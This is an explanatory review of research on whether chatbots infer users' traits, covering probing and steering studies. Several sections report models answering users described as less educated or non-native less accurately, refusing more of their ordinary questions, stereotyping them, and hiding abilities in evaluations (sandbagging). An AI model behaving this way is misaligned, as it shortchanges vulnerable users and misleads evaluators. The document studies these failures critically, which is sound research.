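# Language models' internal models of users and whether they amount to judgments of competence

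## How a chatbot comes to infer things about the person it is talking to

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the way a person writes to them affects their replies. A message can carry signs of its writer's age, schooling, fluency in English or disability, sometimes because the writer mentions them and sometimes through vocabulary and spelling alone. In some experiments, models have answered people who show such signs less accurately, in simpler terms or in a patronizing tone. Why this happens is an open question. The models may only be correlating kinds of wording with kinds of reply, or they may be estimating who the user is, judging the user to be less able, or even being condescending. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot works.

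### Prediction, activations and the assistant

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers cut a large collection of documents into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The right next token can depend on a word the model has not yet written. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in a comment that a reader copied into the discussion of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer", and it can only get the "An" right if it has already determined that the next word begins with a vowel.

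A language model converts text into probabilities for the next token through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model in which each layer represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. These activations depend on the conversation, while the model's weights are set in training and are the same for every user. So whatever a model carries about a particular person must be in the text of the conversation or in the activations computed from it.

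A model trained only to predict text continues documents, so it may respond to a question with another question. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights, often using human ratings, until the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. The resulting chatbot still writes one token at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the improvement in AI systems to post-training.

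In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network that learns to predict text also learns to simulate a wide range of characters, which they call personas. Predicting how a forum thread will continue, for example, requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, in whose voice the chatbot writes. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the Assistant with Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he never existed. The dialogue also includes a user, and the training that taught the network to simulate characters also encourages it to infer who is writing.

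### Why predicting a text means guessing at its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy world that shows the mechanism about as cleanly as one could wish. Imagine an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor. Some believe one set of propositions, A. Others believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and simply lists things that the author believes. A program that wants to predict the next proposition in an article does best if it first works out who is writing:

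p(next proposition | article so far) = Σ p(next proposition | author) × p(author | article so far)

The sum runs over the three kinds of author. The last factor is a guess about the writer, and every new proposition sharpens it.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Nothing in the data identified the authors, but a simple classifier that read the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time, which is about as accurate as possible. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will draw all five from the same set one time in sixteen by chance, so a perfect reasoner would be right in 47 cases out of 48. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of A-type articles, it produced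 A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text, though it is messier. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

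Both networks learned to profile writers as a by-product of learning to predict the next word, though nobody designed them to. For a model trained on much of the internet, useful guesses include the writer's age, nationality and schooling, since all of these affect how people write.

By 2023 chatbots were good enough at inferring personal attributes to worry privacy researchers. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models infer attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles; the best results reached 85% accuracy on the first guess. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) described a similar test of GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. The model read about 300 words of each person's essays from 2012 dating profiles and inferred attributes such as the writer's sex and whether they had been to college. Its results were compared with a baseline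 that used only the proportions in the population.

| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| College education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 and under, or over) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

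The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). GPT-3.5 did well on gender, education and ethnicity. On age, it was right somewhat more often than the baseline, but its probabilities were no better. On sexual orientation, it did worse than a guess based only on population figures. Gendered words explain little of its success on gender, since leaving out the profiles that contained them lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%.

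These results are out of date. The best recent models are far better at such guesses, though performance varies widely between models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), models matched three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and the older GPT-4o 25%, where chance would give 33%. With only three texts, this is a case study, and Lee chose the texts to be difficult. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the weaker models mostly took formal phrasing as a sign of an adult. Even Claude Fable 5 depended on having the ages to choose from. It placed the teenager's answer correctly in 92% of trials when given the three ages and in 26% when it had to name an age without them.

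A chatbot that adapts to its users adapts to whatever it has inferred about them, true or false, so its wrong guesses matter as much as its right ones. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people identified themselves and had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, infer traits such as gender and age from the rest. The model recognized 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, largely because it took technical questions as a sign of a man. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Often a model doesn't need to guess, because users disclose the information themselves. About a third of the 1.24 million unfiltered messages contained personal information, and the largest category was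 jobs and education.

In all of these author-guessing tests, the researchers asked the model who the author was. The results don't establish that a model makes such guesses unasked, while answering a question about something else. *Language Models Model Us* also notes that the test treated users like any other authors, whereas chat training may well give "the user" a special role and lead the model to make inferences specific to that role.

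### Two people ask about road salt

Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same science question. The first writes in fluent technical English and asks how sodium chloride lowers the freezing point of water on a road surface. The second mentions having left school at fifteen and asks why salt melts the ice on roads. The chatbot explains to the first how dissolved ions interfere with freezing, and warns that salt stops working below about −21 °C. It tells the second that salt makes it harder for water to freeze, which is why trucks spread it in winter.

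The second answer contains nothing false, but it is less detailed and omits the fact that someone with an icy driveway in a very cold place would most want to know. The two messages also differ in both vocabulary and what they disclose, as real messages usually do.

Someone who looks at this pair of answers could make any of five claims about it:

1. The answers differ, and the early leaver's is the poorer one.
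2. The model carries information about the user. Its activations encode something about the early leaver as a person, such as little schooling.
3. That information causes the difference. Had the model encoded a different user, the same message would have brought a fuller answer.
4. The information is a judgment that the user is less able, an estimate that the early leaver could not follow or use the fuller answer.
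5. The judgment is condescension, and the system itself holds it.

Each claim adds something to the ones above it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

A chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same message sent twice can get two different answers, and a difference between a single pair of answers proves very little. Even if the early leaver's answers were reliably less detailed across thousands of pairs, the wording of the messages could explain the whole difference. Phrases like "depresses the freezing point" appear in chemistry textbooks, while "why does salt melt ice" appears next to household tips. A model that continues each kind of text in its usual style will give two different answers without estimating anything about either user.

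Even if the activations encode the early leaver's schooling, that information might not affect the answer. Models infer a great deal about people that may have no bearing on the task. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the likeliest author of an unpublished draft from 125 words of it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, re-identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News at high precision. But a model that can identify Piper would not necessarily answer her question about road salt differently. Andreas therefore stated two theses, that models infer properties of an author and that those properties shape the output, and tested each separately. Chen and colleagues did the same for chatbot users, first reading attributes from the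 activations with simple classifiers (probes) and then changing the activations to see whether the answers changed (steering).

A chatbot's explanations of its answers are poor evidence of how it reached them. Piper found that the reasons models gave for identifying her were often nonsense. In Lee's experiment, 68 of the 114 explanations that DeepSeek V4 produced after seeing the correct ages mentioned stereotyping, far more than for any other model. Yet in the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models.

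Even a proven cause of a model's replies need not be a judgment about ability. A model could encode the fact that someone left school at fifteen and then write plainly because plain replies tend to follow such remarks in its training text, without estimating what the person could understand. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026), seven models estimated from a workplace's Slack messages how much individual colleagues knew in various domains. Their estimates differed from the colleagues' own ratings by 21 to 33 points out of 100 on average. An estimate of knowledge is closer to a judgment of competence than a guess about schooling is, but it still falls short of one, because someone who left school at fifteen may know no chemistry and still follow a full explanation of it.

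Good teachers often judge that a pupil has not met an idea yet, and choose their words accordingly, without condescending to the pupil. Condescension requires assuming superiority as well as making a low estimate of someone. It also requires someone to hold that attitude, and it is unclear who that would be in a chatbot. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, a character, from the network that generates the character's lines. If that distinction is right, condescension in a reply might belong to the Assistant rather than the network, as a villain's malice belongs to the villain rather than the novelist.

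## Whether there is an internal model of the user

A chatbot can judge a user only if it has an internal estimate of who the user is. To count as a user model, that estimate must carry information about the person and affect the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMa2Chat-13B for both, using probes and steering. Much of the later work either extends their method or disputes what it established.

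### Reading a user's schooling from the activations

Chen and colleagues first needed conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real chat logs rarely include these labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play the users. They assigned each role-played user an attribute, such as one of three levels of education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond). They released between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

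They ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat-13B and added an unfinished sentence at the end, such as "I think the education level of this user is". The next word would have to name a level, so whatever the network has worked out about the user's schooling should be present in its activations at that point. Call the list of 5,120 activations at any one layer x. The probe is another list of 5,120 numbers, θ, with a separate list for each category, and its output is

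p(college | x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product θ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts θ until the probabilities fit the labels. θ can also be pictured as a direction in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The further the activations lie along it, the higher the probability of a college education. Researchers like such simple probes because a complicated one can learn to solve the problem itself, and then its success is weak evidence about the model.

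On conversations held out of training, the probes were right between 94% (for gender) and 98% (for age) of the time. But adding the sentence is close to asking the model who the user is, and the model might form an estimate only because of it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate set, the control probes, on activations from the end of the user's message, when the model is about to give an ordinary answer. These were right 91% to 96% of the time. For education they were right 93% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common level.

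### How much the wording alone gives away

Those figures are impressive only if the task is hard. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the same labels from the same conversations without a language model. Garg trained a linear classifier on weighted counts of each conversation's words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Most common category | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
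|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All columns show accuracy. The reading probes, which use the added sentence, do no better than word counts after accounting for uncertainty, and every control probe does slightly worse. On education, word counts scored 0.97 and the reading probe scored 0.96. A probe could therefore reach these scores even if the model had inferred nothing about its users beyond what their vocabulary reveals.

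Garg's paper is about what a probe score can mean in general. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the user than the text does. What a probe can reveal is that the model has got something out of the text that a cruder method would miss. Garg therefore places each score between two reference points. The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the attribute, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and only a score inside that gap is evidence that the model has done any work. For a numerical target T,

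floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where O is the simple description. This is the share of the variation in T that a perfect predictor could account for from O alone. The ceiling has the same form with the full input in place of O. For categories such as education levels, Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier research on geography in Llama-2 provides an example of a good result. The spelling of a place's name predicts its coordinates with a score of 0.61, which is the floor. A probe on the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91. Garg sets the ceiling at 1, so the probe recovers 0.30 of the 0.39 headroom, or 77%. That model has evidently learned some geography that spelling doesn't supply.

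For education, the headroom is 0.03, and the reading probe scores 0.01 below the floor. The formula gives about −1/3 from these rounded figures (Garg reports −0.24), but it would have given about +1/3 if the probe had scored just 0.02 higher. With this little headroom, the ratio mostly measures noise, and Garg uses the raw comparison instead.

The floor is this high because of how the conversations came about. A language model with instructions to play someone with little schooling will make the schooling obvious. Garg got almost the same accuracy from the users' turns alone, so the giveaways are in what the role-played users write, and the chatbot's replies add little. Some of the giveaways are just habits of the model doing the role-play. A classifier that Garg trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's scored 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and only 0.76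 for gender. (The released data contain no LLaMa2Chat conversations for education.)

Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that a language model has an internal model of its user, but adds that they don't rule one out. Because the baseline accuracy is so close to the maximum, a network could get the same score whether it had a detailed estimate of its user or none. A better test needs text that doesn't make the attribute obvious.

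One result from Chen's group is harder to explain by wording. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up presented in 2025, Chen, Wu and colleagues took probes trained on role-played conversations and applied them, without further training, to Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. Garg's word counts lost much of their accuracy on gender when moved from one role-playing model to another, so they would probably do badly on human writing from a different kind of website. The follow-up didn't test this, however, as it includes no wording-only score for the Reddit comments. Gender may also transfer more easily than schooling.

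### What steering adds

Garg's floor concerns reading, and Garg says plainly that it doesn't test whether a model uses what a probe reads. Steering does test that. Chen and colleagues took a control probe's weights for some target category and added a multiple of them to the model's activations, at several layers, while it wrote its answer:

x′ = x + Nθ

The researchers left the user's message unchanged and moved the activations along the direction that the probe associates with, for example, college. N sets how far the activations move. For each attribute, they prepared 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on it, and they counted a success when the answer changed to suit the new attribute. Success rates ranged from 0.93 (28 of 30 questions) to 1.00. When one question asked about flights to Hawaii, the options the chatbot offered depended on the socioeconomic status that the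 researchers had set in its activations.

The 2025 follow-up extended this to several open models and framed it as a causal mediation analysis, which tests each link in a chain of causes. One link runs from the user's message to the internal representation. Chen and colleagues measured it with probes, and by deleting single words from a message to see how far each had moved the probe's reading. The other link runs from the representation to the answer, and they measured it by steering, or editing the representation. Across 120 user requests, these edits had the same effects on the answers as telling the model the attribute outright. As they raised the represented socioeconomic status step by step, the prices of the things the model suggested also changed gradually.

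When an edit to the activations changes the model's answer to an identical message, the message's wording can't explain the difference. This rules out the simplest deflationary explanation, that the probes detect only traces of vocabulary that play no part in the answer. Something along θ affects what the model writes, even if the floor is high.

It is less clear what the direction represents. It comes from the same role-played conversations, in which users with little schooling presumably also write simpler sentences and ask about different things. It could therefore represent a kind of conversation, such as plain talk about everyday matters, rather than the user. Steering along it would then produce a plainer answer for the same reason that a plain question does. The Hawaii example is harder to explain this way because simple sentences have nothing to do with airfares, although conversations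 with poorer role-played users may well include more talk about saving money. For education, the two explanations predict nearly the same result, since a model would give a simpler answer whether it represented the user as an early school leaver or had merely shifted to a simpler style. Steering is therefore least informative about education, which is the most important attribute here.

Steering the activations can also produce effects that don't occur in ordinary use. Suppose that steering toward "some schooling" removes the warning about −21 °C from an answer about road salt. The early leaver's own message still might not move the activations far enough to remove it. A researcher could test this by keeping the early leaver's message, moving the activations to where the fluent writer's were, and checking whether the warning came back. The mediation analysis partly addresses this question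 by measuring both links. But an edit and a statement can have the same effect on an answer through different mechanisms, so the match between them doesn't establish how much of the statement's effect passes through the edited activations.

The test questions also favored finding an effect. Chen and colleagues picked them because the answers might depend on the user, which is less obviously true of a question about salt and ice. They counted a change in an answer as a success if it suited the new attribute, and such a change could just as well be an improvement. Their evidence supports the claim that these models contain directions that correlate with user attributes, and that moving along those directions changes answers in the way the attributes would. This is a more modest claim than their suggestion that the user model is "a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition".

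### What the model's answers take for granted

Labels that record who the user really is also have a drawback, because the model may be wrong about the user. If it assumes a woman is a man because she asks about programming, an accurate reading of its user model should be "male", but a probe trained on true labels would learn to treat that reading as a mistake. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead used what they call the model's revealed belief about the user.

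Their idea is to look at what an answer presupposes. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the U.S. dollar. If the model gives the rate against the euro, it has treated the user as French, whatever it would reply to a direct question about nationality. To make this precise, Choi and colleagues take a conversation x and append follow-up questions z₁, …, zₖ, one at a time, whose answers depend on the attribute. The model M produces an answer to each,

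yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ])

and a second language model classifies each answer by the value of the attribute that it assumes. The average or majority of these verdicts is the revealed belief. The term describes a pattern in a model's answers and doesn't settle whether the pattern would meet a philosopher's standard for belief. For schooling, a suitable follow-up might be a request for a chemistry book to read next. A model that recommended a children's book would have revealed a low estimate, even if it politely declined to guess at anyone's education.

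Choi and colleagues built two datasets and borrowed a third:

- **SynthSys** covers 80 categories of attribute. Each example pairs a system prompt (background instructions to the chatbot) with a question that turns on the attribute. For instance, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat a day.
- **SelfDescribe** starts from 4,000 stereotyped first-person descriptions, such as that of someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. Each is followed by a request for a Wikipedia-style biography box about the user.
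- **PRISM** contains real conversations between people and chatbots, along with the people's survey answers about themselves.

Models have defaults, such as assuming that a user lives in the United States, which could easily be mistaken for inferences about the user. For SynthSys, Choi and colleagues therefore kept an example only if the model's answers assumed the intended value and were more likely to do so with the system prompt than without it. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for Llama-3.1-70B.

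A decoder was trained to read the activations. It starts as a copy of the model under study, takes in activations from the original, and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as what gender the model thinks the user is. During training it received only the activations from the user's question, so that it couldn't copy the attribute from the system prompt.

A decoder has to pass two tests. The consistency test requires its answers to match the revealed belief. The control test requires that when researchers alter the activations to change the decoder's answer, the model's behavior changes to match the new answer. Without the control test, a decoder could be detecting something that correlates with the behavior but doesn't cause it.

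A decoder can pass the consistency test and fail the control test. A decoder that read one middle layer read attributes about as well as one that read every layer. But when Choi and colleagues altered the activations until the single-layer decoder's answer switched to the new attribute, the model's behavior changed much less. For most pairs of attributes, control worked well only through the decoder that read every layer. Apparently, information can be easy to read in a layer where changing it has little effect, which is a reason for caution about any probe that hasn't been tested with an intervention.

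They also intervened without using the decoder, by finding and turning up small groups of neurons that pushed the model toward a particular country (14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea). The model's answers moved toward that country, and so did the decoder's readings, although the decoder's training had included no such interventions.

In PRISM, which contains real conversations, Choi and colleagues could measure revealed belief only for gender and only for the smaller Llama model, because most follow-up questions biased the answers too strongly. When they asked for a story about the user, for example, the model almost always made the main character a woman. They instead asked for a biography box and an obituary of the user, and kept only the conversations in which both assumed the same gender, whether or not it was correct. The decoder matched the users' true gender 61% of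 the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly, and matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

The decoder was poor at identifying users' real gender, with 61% accuracy, but it agreed with the model's assumptions 73% of the time. If it had only been picking up traces of users' real gender, we would not expect it to agree more with the model's assumptions than with the facts. It also predicted those assumptions better than a linear probe trained on the true labels, even though only the probe had been trained on PRISM. This is fairly good evidence that the decoder was reading the model's estimate of gender, including its mistakes.

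Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with probes and with direct questions, but not with a classifier that sees only the wording. Because the model's assumption also depends on the wording, such a classifier might predict it well too. An obituary also needs pronouns, so a model writing one must settle on a gender. It may do so only at that point, without having formed an estimate while it was answering questions about credit card debt. Choi and colleagues caution that passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a decoder has identified the model's true representation of the user, which may not even be well defined.

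Direct questions did much worse with the larger model. Llama-3.1-70B stated the user's gender correctly in 26% of free-form answers and 6% of multiple-choice answers, while its decoder was correct 47% of the time. Gender is a sensitive subject, and Choi and colleagues suspect that asking directly will become less reliable as models become more capable. A chatbot's failure to mention an estimate is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

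This evidence tells us little about schooling. The reported tests cover gender, age, religion, place, occupation, employment and marital status, but not education or expertise. The definition does give "degree of technical proficiency" as an example of what a user model might contain.

### When a user's interests contradict what the user has said

In the role-played conversations from Chen's group, what users say about themselves is mixed with stereotypes about people like them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The user opens either with a statement about themselves, such as being 16 years old, or with a bare greeting. In six more rounds, the user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends, mentioning details that are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical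 of some group, like miso soup or going to the mall. The study covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

They trained their probes only on the opening introductions, with an extra category for introductions that gave no information. This partly answers Garg's objection. A probe trained only on phrases like "I am Asian" can't have learned that miso soup is a clue, so if its reading changes when miso soup comes up, the association probably comes from the model. Garg makes the same argument about probes for truth. A wording-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers performed at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97 on them.

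The readings changed by very different amounts in different models. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content and no stated race, Gemma's probe gave "Asian" 98.8% of the time, up from 7.4% in neutral conversations. Llama's rose from 0% to 24.6%. When asked directly about the user's race, gender, age or status, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests, which work much like Choi's follow-up questions, sometimes elicited the stereotype. When the user asked for a story about attending a festival of "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

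Some of this may reflect the topic of the conversation rather than the user. A conversation that keeps mentioning miso soup is about Asian food regardless of who the user is, and the model's own earlier replies may well have added words like "Japanese". The festival story is better evidence, since "my culture" can only refer to the user. The probes also behaved oddly at times. In neutral conversations, their readings for Llama and Gemma drifted toward classifying the user as a child.

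In some conversations, the stereotypes conflicted with the group the user had stated. The probes for Llama and OLMo mostly still gave the stated group, except on gender, where Llama's probe was wrong up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's probe gave the stated group less reliably. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it gave the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Gender stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers to indirect questions, which mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

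Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the estimate by steering. When they steered the model toward the group that the user had stated, it rated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Its answers also mentioned the group more often. When the steering was too strong, the model wrote only the group's name.

Steering toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. The probe's "no information" direction may indicate little more than that the user has only said hello, in which case moving along it would leave the effect of the later stereotypes in place. Replacing a wrong estimate was easier than removing one. This is a problem for people who want a chatbot to make no assumptions about them, because they haven't given it an alternative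 to the stereotype.

### Reading and rewriting the same estimate

Probes trained on explicit statements about a user, such as "I left school at fifteen", may not work well on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* for 13 attributes, including education. Following the approach of Neplenbroek and colleagues, they put explicit cues about the user in front of 100 everyday tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then tested the probes on natural conversations, a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common categories equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.99 on explicit cues to 0.43 on the natural conversations. It fell about as far in the other two models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

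Holmov and colleagues instead start from natural conversations and use two frozen copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, processes the conversation. The other, the student, gets only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as how educated the user is. A small trainable link compresses the teacher's activations at one layer, h, into 128 numbers, v = Ah, and adds them to the student's activations through another matrix, B. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match those the model gives when it has the whole conversation. Everything in the student's answers that depends on this particular user therefore has to pass through those 128 numbers.

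Probes trained on the compressed numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations in Llama, well above the 0.43 from explicit cues. The target for the natural conversations was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user. This answer is a better guide to the model's estimates than a true label would be, but it relies on the kind of direct question that Choi and colleagues found unreliable for gender.

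The same numbers can also be changed. To change "male" to "female", for instance, Holmov and colleagues took the average difference between the two groups' numbers and added it to the activations through B. In Llama, this flipped 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user. An equally strong push in a random direction flipped 13%, and a push along the average difference in the raw activations flipped 21%. The random comparison is needed because any hard enough push will disturb a model's answers, and how hard depends on the model. In Qwen, random pushes flipped 27% of answers, and the learned direction flipped only about twice as many.

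Most of this evidence is about what a model answers when asked about the user. For ordinary requests, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a film recommendation or the hero of a story changing after an edit, but no success rate. In Llama, editing one attribute also flipped the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. This could matter a good deal for schooling. If an edit toward little education also lowers the model's estimate of the user's age, the model may simplify its answer because it takes the user for a child.

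## Less accurate answers and more refusals for users described as less educated

Steering can change a chatbot's answer without making it worse, so researchers need questions with known right answers to test whether some users get worse answers. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic put a short biography of the user before questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Some biographies described a very educated person and others a very uneducated one. The models gave less accurate answers to the users described as very uneducated.

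Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses the word differently, for models that hide their abilities when a good performance would count against them, for instance after researchers tell a model that they won't deploy it if it gets more than half its answers right. Perez and colleagues trace the behavior they describe to the people who rate answers during post-training. Raters who don't know a subject can't check an answer, so they tend to reward the one that agrees with what they already believe. A model trained on their ratings could learn, without any strategy of hiding its abilities, to give accurate answers to users who seem able to check them and to repeat popular mistakes to users who don't.

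The test used a single benchmark and models that the public couldn't access. Perez and colleagues also didn't report scores for prompts without a biography, so the gap could have come from educated users getting better answers than usual rather than uneducated users getting worse ones. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, add that the published description is too incomplete to repeat the experiment exactly.

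### Four users and 1,817 questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT ran a larger version on three widely available models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. They used all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. All were multiple-choice, and the researchers instructed the models to pick one option. They asked every question with a biography in front of it and, as a control, without one. They marked each reply correct, incorrect or, if the model chose no option, refused. A refusal therefore lowers the accuracy score as much as a mistake does.

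Four of the biographies combine two levels of education with two levels of fluency in English. Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who apologizes for her English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling, likes the same hobbies and writes broken English.

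On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, Claude was less accurate for both groups. Llama's accuracy fell for the non-native speakers, though the evidence was weak, and GPT-4's small drops for less educated users could have been due to chance. The largest drops overall were for Alexei, who is both less educated and a non-native speaker.

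Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than schooling, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote two more pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian. Within each pair, the hobbies and other details were identical and the language was very similar, leaving education as the main difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
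|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The three models behaved so differently that an average across them would mean little. GPT-4 showed no significant effect of education. Llama scored 12 to 23 points lower on SciQ with any of the four biographies than with none, and lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it scored higher with every biography than with none, and highest for the less educated Iranian. The presence of a biography seems to have affected Llama more than the level of education it described.

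Claude is the only one of the three models with a clear education effect in this experiment, and the size of that effect depends heavily on the user's nationality. Claude scored about 2.5 points lower on each test when the American user was described as less educated rather than more educated. For the Iranian user, the drop was 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ.

A third experiment varied the user's country. For highly educated users, Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted biographies that real PhD students had put online, changing the names, countries and universities. The country made almost no difference to GPT-4 or Llama. Compared with no biography, Claude scored 2 to 6 points lower for the Iranian students and, on TruthfulQA, 3 to 4 points higher for the Chinese students. With less educated versions of these users, Claude's SciQ score was about 92% for the Americans, 84% for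 the Chinese and 80% for the Iranians. GPT-4's SciQ score dropped by 2 to 3 points for all six less educated users, which had not happened with the matched pairs.

The detailed results of these last two experiments contain 96 comparisons with the control, and the most lenient significance threshold is p < 0.1. If biographies had no effect, about ten comparisons would meet that threshold by chance. A two-point drop for one model on one test is therefore weak evidence, but chance can't explain a fall from 95.6% to 69.3% over 1,000 questions.

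### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 3.61% of the questions when given no biography, 3.32% for educated Americans, 3.01% for less educated Americans, 3.77% for educated foreigners and 10.9% for less educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama never refused more than 2% for any group. MIT News' *Study* (2026) gives the same headline figures in its account of the version that Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

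Claude therefore refused more often only when users were described as both less educated and foreign. Refusals also account for a good part of Claude's lost accuracy. Its refusal rate for less educated foreign users was about 7 points above the control. Accuracy scores are available for five such users, and they average about 11 points below the control across both tests. The two figures don't cover exactly the same biographies, but they suggest that up to two-thirds of the loss came from refusals and the rest from wrong answers.

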